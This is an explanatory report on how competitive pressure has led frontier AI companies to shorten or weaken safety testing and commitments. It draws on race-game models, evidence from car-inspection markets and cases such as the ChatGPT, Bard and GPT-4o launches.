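# How competitive pressure erodes AI companies' safety restraint

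## What is safety restraint, and what does it mean for competition to erode it?

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A frontier company is one that works at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Frontier companies compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power, and most of them also warn that their technology could cause grave harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. A restraint is a costly step that a company takes, or promises to take, for the sake of safety, such as holding back a finished model or promising in writing to stop training under certain conditions. Several frontier companies have adopted restraints since 2019.

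Erosion means the shortening, weakening, non-fulfilment or removal of a restraint. The basic reason to expect it is that restraint requires money or time, so a rival that does without it may pull ahead. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, an overview from early 2026. In the same article, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, blamed the companies. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

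### The companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints that arm's board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, as of October 2025 the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. OpenAI has raised more money since, including $122 billion in March 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports a further $11 billion in November and puts OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centers above $665 billion.

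Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, Associated Press). Anthropic is contractually obliged to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years. Amazon and Google own large stakes, projected at 14.7% and 13.7% before a late increase in the size of the offering (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*). Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

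Google DeepMind is the AI division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, can pay for it with revenue from advertising and cloud computing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also pays for its models with advertising revenue, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its shareholder votes.

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, became part of the rocket company SpaceX early in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion on the stock market that June, in a sale that left Musk with 82.4% of the votes, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). The company had a net loss of $4.3 billion in the first quarter, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (2026).

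Microsoft is a profitable, publicly traded software company. It trains its own models but matters more as a cloud partner, a large computing provider that supplies an AI company and often owns part of it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI secured Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights.

Google, Meta and Microsoft can use money from their other businesses to fund an unprofitable model for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to get it from investors, lenders and paying users.

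### From training to release

A language model begins with a long and expensive training run, in which it learns to predict text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet writing. Developers now train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Testers inside the company, and sometimes outside it, measure whether the model has dangerous abilities and try to trick it into misbehaving, a practice called red-teaming. Meanwhile, engineers build safeguards such as classifiers, which are programs that scan users' messages and the model's output and block content of concern. Executives decide whether to launch, and the company usually publishes a system card, which reports the safety tests. These stages overlap, because testers often examine early versions during training.

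A safety team can cause delay at several points along this path. It can object before the training run starts if company rules say that the next level of capability requires protections that do not yet exist. During testing, it can ask for more weeks or another experiment. If a result crosses a threshold, the team can insist that the matching safeguards work before anyone outside the company gets access. At the end, it can advise against the launch or argue for a narrower one.

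Many companies have put such conditions into a safety framework, a set of published rules that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and a model that passes a capability threshold needs the protections of the next level up. Anthropic (2026) said that it wanted staff to treat important safeguards as "requirements for launching (and training) new models", and that it switched on the third level for relevant models in May 2025.

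Whether a safety team can stop a launch or only argue against it depends on who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the business. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the two boards were otherwise virtually identical after the 2025 restructuring. Largely the same people therefore oversee both safety, on behalf of the nonprofit, and the business.

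Some safety questions also take longer to answer than the next model takes to build. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk but found the results ambiguous, in part because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A safety team that insists on a conclusive answer may therefore be asking for a delay longer than the gap between two generations of models, rather than a few more weeks of testing.

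### Kinds of restraint

The simplest form of restraint is withholding a model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and released a much smaller one instead.

That decision became a staged release, in which a developer publishes increasingly large versions of a model and watches for misuse in between. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version was 8% of the full size and the next about a quarter. A larger one followed in August, and OpenAI published the complete model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), in November.

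Testing is a form of restraint when it delays a product that could already earn money. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the months until its launch in March 2023 testing and adjusting it. Companies can also show restraint by setting aside staff and computing power for safety research that brings in no revenue. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

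A company that limits how its models are used can lose customers. Anthropic refused to let its models serve autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in early 2026 the US Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labeling the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models for use on classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves wide room for military use. Refusing can also make up for some of the lost business. Axios noted that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days after the dispute.

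The last kind of restraint is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's original policy contained one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, summarizes it as a commitment to halt development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was less direct. It said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran safety procedures. A company sacrifices nothing on the day it makes a pause commitment, only later, when stopping would hurt it most.

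### Four ways a restraint erodes

Suppose a company publicly promises to test each new model for eight weeks before launch, but has always taken twelve. If it now takes eight, it has shortened its testing without breaking the promise. It could also weaken the promise by rewriting it to say that testing will last "an appropriate period", break it by launching after three weeks while the text still says eight, or remove it by deleting the passage.

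Some of these changes are easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, but a cut in testing time from twelve weeks to eight may leave no public trace. A count of known cases will therefore overrepresent changes to written rules and the companies that have such rules.

People also disagree about which label fits. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the policy in February 2026, and Mowshowitz reported in the AI newsletter essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider this a broken commitment. Anthropic replies that it always planned the policy as a "living document" and that it acted before its models reached the higher levels. On those facts, Anthropic removed a rule rather than violating it. The critics must also argue that a promise to pause in a future emergency is worth little if the company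 can cancel it before the emergency arrives. That is a reasonable view of what made the pledge valuable, but it is a different charge from saying that Anthropic met the condition for pausing and continued anyway.

A loosened rule does not by itself prove that danger has increased. The old rule may have guarded against a risk that turned out to be small, or a faster test may find the same faults in half the time. A company's safeguards may improve while its rules loosen; Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, became more accurate over the life of its policy. OpenAI's final release of GPT-2 does not count as erosion either, because the company had planned it from the start of the staged release. Danger can also grow while the rules stay the same, since eight weeks of testing may be ample for one model and far too little for a successor with many more abilities. Showing that danger has increased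 requires evidence about the model and its safeguards, and that evidence is often thin. Anthropic concedes that because its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is low, but that these tests cannot establish that the risk is high either.

### Channels, triggers and lags

A channel is a route by which competition affects a company's decisions, either through people such as investors, staff or customers, or through contracts. The trigger is the dated event that starts the pressure through a channel, and the lag is the time from the trigger to the first documented erosion of safety restraint. Suppose a rival launches a stronger model on March 1, customers begin to leave, and the company cuts its test schedule on March 20. The channel is customers, the trigger is the launch, and the lag is 19 days.

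Competitive triggers don't always erode restraint. Other developers released language models larger than GPT-2 from August 2019 onward, but OpenAI kept to its staged plan, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Such cases have no lag between trigger and erosion to measure, but leaving them out would overstate the effect of competition.

The measure runs to the first *documented* erosion, so its accuracy depends on record-keeping. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a dated list of nine versions, four of them from April to July 2026. But few companies publish the dates of their internal testing decisions, so for shortened tests the true lag may be much shorter than the recorded one. A short lag also doesn't prove that competition caused the change, because the company may have decided on it before the rival moved.

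### How far to trust the evidence

Company documents are the best source for a rule's wording and when it changed, but a poor source for motives, since the company picks which reasons to give. Filings with financial regulators are more reliable on ownership and money, because companies face legal liability for false statements in them. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Musk "will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval". Press reports differ on his exact share, with SiliconANGLE giving 82.4% and Michigan Public roughly 85%.

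Yet lawyers and bankers write filings to sell shares, and the figures still need interpreting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to pay for safety. Ortutay called the company unprofitable under standard accounting rules, while Mowshowitz called it profitable, arguing that an $80 billion "loss" came from revaluing notes as the stock rose. Anyone arguing that financial strain forced a decision has to settle such disputes first.

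Court records can be better evidence of motive than anything a company publishes, especially when they include private messages from before the dispute began. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, made early emails between its founders public. However, the parties to a case choose to file what helps them. Witnesses can be punished for lying, but they may be recalling events from years earlier, and they often have a grievance or a reputation to protect.

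Leaks can expose what a company would rather hide, but usually without the documents that would explain it. In May 2024, Vox published exit agreements showing that OpenAI had threatened to take away the equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. Silence from former staff in those years is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Press reports vary most in reliability. A report based on several named witnesses and a document deserves more weight than one that repeats another outlet's anonymous sources. Deutscher's account of OpenAI's November funding, for example, relies on unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and it gives the valuation as $1.25 billion in the text but $1.25 trillion in the headline.

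Motive is the hardest thing to establish, even when a company explains its own decision. In its post on the 2026 policy change, Anthropic cited ambiguous test results, an anti-regulatory political climate and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation. A company that blames competition also shifts responsibility onto its rivals, so even that admission needs support from dates, internal records or the behavior of companies under less pressure.

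## Why would a careful company loosen its safeguards when a rival does?

A company can care about safety, judge its own model correctly and still release it sooner than it would like. When it has a rival, the company has more to lose by waiting, and waiting may prevent less harm. This can create a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off holding back together but each expects to gain by going ahead.

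### One release decision, in invented numbers

Suppose a company has finished a model and its safety team asks for six more weeks of testing. The figures are invented. A close rival sells a similar product, so each week of delay would cost the company $50 million in lost business, or $300 million in total. The testing would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost the company $20 billion, so the testing is worth $200 million to the company. Waiting would cost more than that, so the company releases the model without the extra testing.

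If the company has no close rival, its customers have nowhere better to go. Each week of delay then costs $20 million, or $120 million for six weeks, so the same company, with the same concern for safety, decides to wait.

Now suppose the company has slower rivals that are too far behind to take its customers this month, but it believes their models would cause half of the harm anyway. It then credits the delay with preventing only $100 million of harm, which is less than the $120 million that waiting would cost, so it releases. Companies also reason this way about themselves.

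The general rule is that the company delays if

share of harm counted × cut in probability × size of loss > weeks of delay × cost per week.

This formula includes only the losses that the company counts. If the disaster would also cost outsiders $180 billion, the six weeks would be worth $2 billion to everyone together, but the company might still release. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons to expect a company to count less than the full loss. Customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns.

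Each channel of competitive pressure works on one or more of these terms.

| Channel | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Rival launches | Cost per week | Customers can leave for a better model |
| Investors and boards | Cost per week | Delay may make the next round of funding harder to raise |
| Computing costs | Cost per week | Bills for chips continue while the new model earns nothing |
| Cloud partners | Cost per week | A partner that supplies chips and money wants a product to sell |
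| Staff departures | Cost per week, cut in probability | Engineers may leave a slow company; without safety staff, extra weeks of testing find fewer faults |
| Belief that only frontier companies have influence | Cost per week | The company counts falling behind as a loss for safety as well as for business |
| Caution recast as irresponsible | Harm avoided | The company subtracts the harm that delay itself supposedly causes |

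In the example, the company decides against a delay once it would cost more than about $33 million a week. Several modest pressures could add up to that, even if none would be enough alone.

### The race model of 2013

The example treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled all sides' choices at once.

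"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

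Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level alone. Take teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. Gain and loss balance at

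*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase. It rises with μ, because cutting corners achieves less when skill mostly decides the race.

How cautious teams are depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, weak teams cut corners more than strong ones. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer.

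With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the 42% to 23%. With *e* at 1, adding a third team raises the no-information risk from zero to 33%.

However, more information does not always increase risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, although neither is ever safer than ignorance on all sides.

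In this model, a company can have high enmity (*e*) without being hostile, if it sincerely believes its rival would handle powerful AI badly. Under the formula, a company with a high *e* takes fewer precautions, so two careful companies that distrust each other can both become less careful.

The model describes a single race with a finish line, where each team chooses its level of safety once. Askell and her coauthors pointed out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, choosing again with each new AI model.

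### What one company achieves by slowing down alone

A company that slows down does not reduce the danger its rivals create. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines this problem with the commercial reward for arriving early. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab, and each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. The central question is how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard for a lab to accept the delay.

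If one rule binds all three labs in the model, the safety gain needed to justify slowing down is 0.25% a month, which just covers the cost of earning money later. A lab that decides for itself requires 8.3%. It needs 0.5 points more because its slowdown removes only its own third of the hazard, and another 7.5 points because arriving early improves its odds of winning the market.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the labs still decide separately but gain nothing commercially from being faster, the chance is 12%.

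These numbers come from assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of commercial competition so that the labs in the model would race at that speed. The model is more useful for showing how the pressures interact. When Gan required every lab to raise the share of computing power it used for safety work from 5% to 25%, the risk fell only to 54%, because the labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster. Competition may therefore make a company less willing to wait even as it spends more on safety.

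### When would mutual assurance be enough?

Companies that would all prefer to hold back might promise one another to do so. Such a promise can work only if each company would hold back when it was sure its rival would too.

Askell and colleagues described the choice with four payoffs. A company gets *a* if both companies develop responsibly, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival's cooperation, it should cooperate when

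*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*. The company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so it would cut them even if it fully trusted the rival to wait. In an assurance problem (also called a stag hunt), *a* is greater than *c*. The company wants to wait if its rival waits, and it cuts corners only because it fears being left behind.

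The invented release decision can be either. Suppose a rival that waits takes no customers, so a six-week delay costs the company $120 million and it comes out $80 million ahead by waiting too. If the rival releases, waiting leaves the company $100 million worse off than releasing. The company should then wait if it thinks the rival is more than 56% likely to wait, and a believable promise from the rival could be enough. If it also thinks the rival's release would cause half the harm anyway, it needs to be 71% sure.

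Suppose the company could also take $100 million of business from a waiting rival by releasing alone. Releasing would then pay $20 million more than waiting even if the rival kept its word, which turns the assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma. A promise would no longer be enough, and something would have to change the payoffs, such as a fine, legal liability or the prospect that the rival will retaliate next time.

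Askell and her coauthors named five things that make cooperation more likely:

- greater trust that others will cooperate
- a larger benefit when everyone does
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting others' restraint
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates

Close competition works against several of these at once, because a small gain in speed can change who leads. Repeated dealings help, since a company that breaks its word can lose the other's cooperation later, but very rapid progress leaves fewer chances to build trust. The paper also assumes that moving first is an advantage. In some industries later entrants do better by learning from the leader, and to the extent that this holds for AI, there is less reason to race.

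Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, showed that the size of the danger can determine which game the companies are playing. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily, and a risk of disaster appears once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the firms can sustain pacing, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work keeps up.

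When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, and the firms face an assurance problem: both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.345 if it races at once. When the danger is high, racing by both firms is no longer stable, because even a firm facing a rival that never slows down gains by slowing for a while. This helps only if the firms start in time. Once capability is far enough ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

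Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden models make pacing harder to sustain. The longer a firm can keep a new model secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. When companies can see and respond to each other's models, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. The 2013 model, which found ignorance safest, did not let anyone respond to what they learned after choosing a safety level.

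In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race by pairing volunteers in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

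Players' choices depended most on what their opponent did. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90%, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings need confirmation because they came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests failed. Those tests did not support the researchers' predictions that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would matter. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company puts outsiders at risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models follow more extreme strategies than people in the same game, so they are no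 substitute for human subjects here.

### Bending, being overtaken and losing cautious staff

Competition can make the industry less careful even if no company lowers its standards. Suppose company A tests its models for twelve weeks, company B tests for three, and each serves half of all users. Weighted by users, the average testing time is 7.5 weeks. If A cuts its testing to six weeks and keeps its share of users, the average drops to 4.5 weeks. If A keeps testing for twelve weeks but loses so many customers to B that it serves only a tenth of users, the average drops to 3.9 weeks. The public is then worse off than if A had cut its testing, even though A's restraint has not eroded.

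Staff departures can produce a third outcome. The people at A who insisted on twelve weeks may leave, and their successors may settle for six without anyone considering B's launch. From outside, this looks the same as bending, but a promise from B would not reverse it, because fear of B did not cause it.

A company that expects to be overtaken has a reason to loosen its safeguards in advance. Loosening safeguards and being overtaken are therefore connected, but each needs its own evidence. Tracking one company over time can show whether it loosened its safeguards, while comparing industry averages may only show that faster companies grew.

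### What vehicle inspections show

Car inspection stations offer far better data than AI companies, because thousands of them apply the same test under the same law. In New York, private stations test cars' emissions at prices fixed by the state, so they can't compete on price. Drivers want to pass, and most of the pollution from a faulty car harms other people. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, so the station could lose repair work as well as inspections.

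Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93%. The effect is small, equivalent to passing slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The researchers estimated that it amounted to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

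Several comparisons suggest that competition was the reason. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient in areas with more competitors. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests mechanics could manipulate more easily. New stations, which needed to win customers, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. Still, Bennett and colleagues cautioned that they could not definitively establish causation, because the number of competitors in an area is not random.

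Chile provides a stronger test because its government decides, through public tenders, how many inspection stations each market has. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to follow the same stations and cars before and after a new competitor arrived. The competitor's entry raised the pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, the rate rose by about 5 points from 90%, so stations rejected only about half as many polluting cars as before. The increase came from existing stations becoming more lenient, not from laxer stations replacing them.

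The effect was strongest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had rivals nearby. The Chilean team also found almost no effect when it applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations compete. Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least two quarters before the newcomer opened, apparently because stations wanted to be known for easy passes by then. Restraint can therefore erode before a rival arrives, and anyone who measures the lag from the rival's launch would miss that early erosion.

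Barahona and colleagues also modeled two competing stations and found that they face an assurance problem over a range of penalties for cheating. Each prefers to be honest if the other is, and both earn more when both are honest than when both cheat. In practice, misreporting began as soon as there was competition, even with only two competitors and a shared interest in honesty. The penalties may have been too low to make honesty stable, or the stations may not have trusted each other.

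The size of these effects does not carry over to AI. Inspection stations have few ways to compete other than leniency, while AI companies can lower prices or offer better models. A driver wants the inspector to miss a fault, but a bank that buys an AI system usually wants it to work safely. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally led those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, but the supplier might invest too little because it did not receive the full benefit. Customers may thus push for protection against toxic or false answers but have less reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt others.

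An AI company also tests its own product, often by standards it wrote itself. Leniency is harder to detect because outsiders have no legal pass mark for counting the models that should have failed. But a disaster could destroy the AI company that caused it, whereas a faulty car does not directly harm the inspector who passed it.

Chile's car inspection markets with few competitors resemble the small group of frontier AI companies more than New York's markets do. Barahona and colleagues propose giving each inspection market to a single station, chosen by tender and supervised by the state, but this remedy would be hard to apply to AI. A sole developer of frontier AI would have far more power than a sole inspector of cars, and the government would have to supervise a technology that the developer understood better than it did.

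## How does a rival's launch shorten safety testing?

A rival's launch usually shortens safety testing indirectly, by giving executives a reason to set a release date. Testing comes near the end of development, so testers get whatever time is left before that date. Suppose a company plans to finish a model six weeks before launch and test it in that time. If training runs five weeks late and the launch date stays the same, testers have one week. The system card may also be late, because staff need the test results to finish it and the product can launch without it.

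Executives set such launch dates partly because they believe being first matters. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, emailed colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks." The email appears in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report.

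### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because it expected a rival to launch first. The company had considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on November 30, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report citing four people familiar with the decision. The software developer Simon Willison similarly concluded from an earlier article, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, that OpenAI released the product mainly to avoid being upstaged.

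Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude earlier in 2022 but was holding it back to do safety research. The withheld model therefore helped to set off another company's launch. Altman was acting on a rumor and could not tell from it whether Anthropic meant to launch soon or keep waiting. Fudenberg and Koh found this problem with hidden models, which make it harder for companies to hold back together.

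The case is good evidence that fear of a rival can bring a launch forward by months, but not that it weakened a particular safeguard. Reuters' sources did not describe any safety test that OpenAI cut to meet the new date.

### Google's response

Google had built chatbots before OpenAI released one. It announced Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, and it let only a few people try a later chatbot, LaMDA. This policy led some of its researchers to leave. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) reports that a former employee told Bloomberg even Google's engineers could struggle to get access to its most advanced models.

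Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red," which upended existing plans and sped up work on AI products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to review the strategy. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives on the council to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, whose team reviewed products against Google's AI principles, later summed up his message to her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

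Google also changed the reviews themselves. A January 2023 New York Times report, carried by the Khaleej Times, described an internal slide presentation on the new approach. Google had set up a "Green Lane" to speed AI products through ethics review. It also planned to find ways for development teams to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

The first documented erosion of restraint had come in December, within a month of ChatGPT's launch, when Gennai told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores products on their readiness for release in several categories, including "fairness," its term for reducing bias. Gennai said a fairness score of 80 or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough for a launch. Products still needed 100% in some categories, such as child safety.

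*An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced Google's chatbot, Bard, on February 6. Trusted testers would try it first, and the wider public would get it "in the coming weeks." Two days later, Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard gave inaccurate information in a promotional video and a company event failed to impress. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger) linked the fall to worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which had just unveiled a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Those worries gave Google a reason to hurry, even though Bard's mistake was a reason to test it for longer.

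Many of Google's staff thought Bard was not ready. One tester reported that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving could result in serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," and nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch, and called it an experiment.

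Gennai disputes that account. She said she corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document, and that a group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She also said reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. If so, calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' power to object to its release. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of products labeled experiments.

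A former employee gave a similar account of edited reviews in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. This may not be independent confirmation, because the same person could have spoken to several news organizations.

Gennai justified the lower fairness score by the need to release products faster, and her reviewers still judged Bard unready after ChatGPT had been public for months. Together with the recording and the slides, this is strong evidence that competition weakened Google's reviews, even though millions of people using ChatGPT without any obvious disaster could also have given Google an honest reason to accept more risk. The reviews were mainly meant to prevent false, biased or harmful answers rather than catastrophes.

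### One week to test GPT-4o

In late 2023 OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework to test models for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through it. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024 that left testers one week for the evaluations, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of three anonymous insiders told the Washington Post, whose July 2024 report appeared in the Sun Journal.

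A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the newspaper a more favorable account. In April, the team and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the evaluations for weeks and arranged for human testers in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team member said that one week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that the schedule was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners," had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

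The fallback plan is sensible when the launch date is fixed, because it lets a safety team block a model without stopping the launch, but it works only if a week is long enough to notice a problem. OpenAI also warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyze them. The staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and they were complaining about how the company treated its new procedure, not about a danger they had found.

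OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google had published the date months earlier, so OpenAI could plan around it. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to launch before the conference, but no one in the Sun Journal's account gave that as the reason. If it was, this is another case in which an upcoming launch put pressure on a rival's testing.

### DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

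DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app soon became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. About a week after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases," according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Chief executives rarely say so openly that a rival has changed their company's schedule. But it is unclear which releases he meant. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, but Altman had said shortly before R1 appeared that o3-mini was only a couple of weeks away. His remark also does not establish that any safety team lost time.

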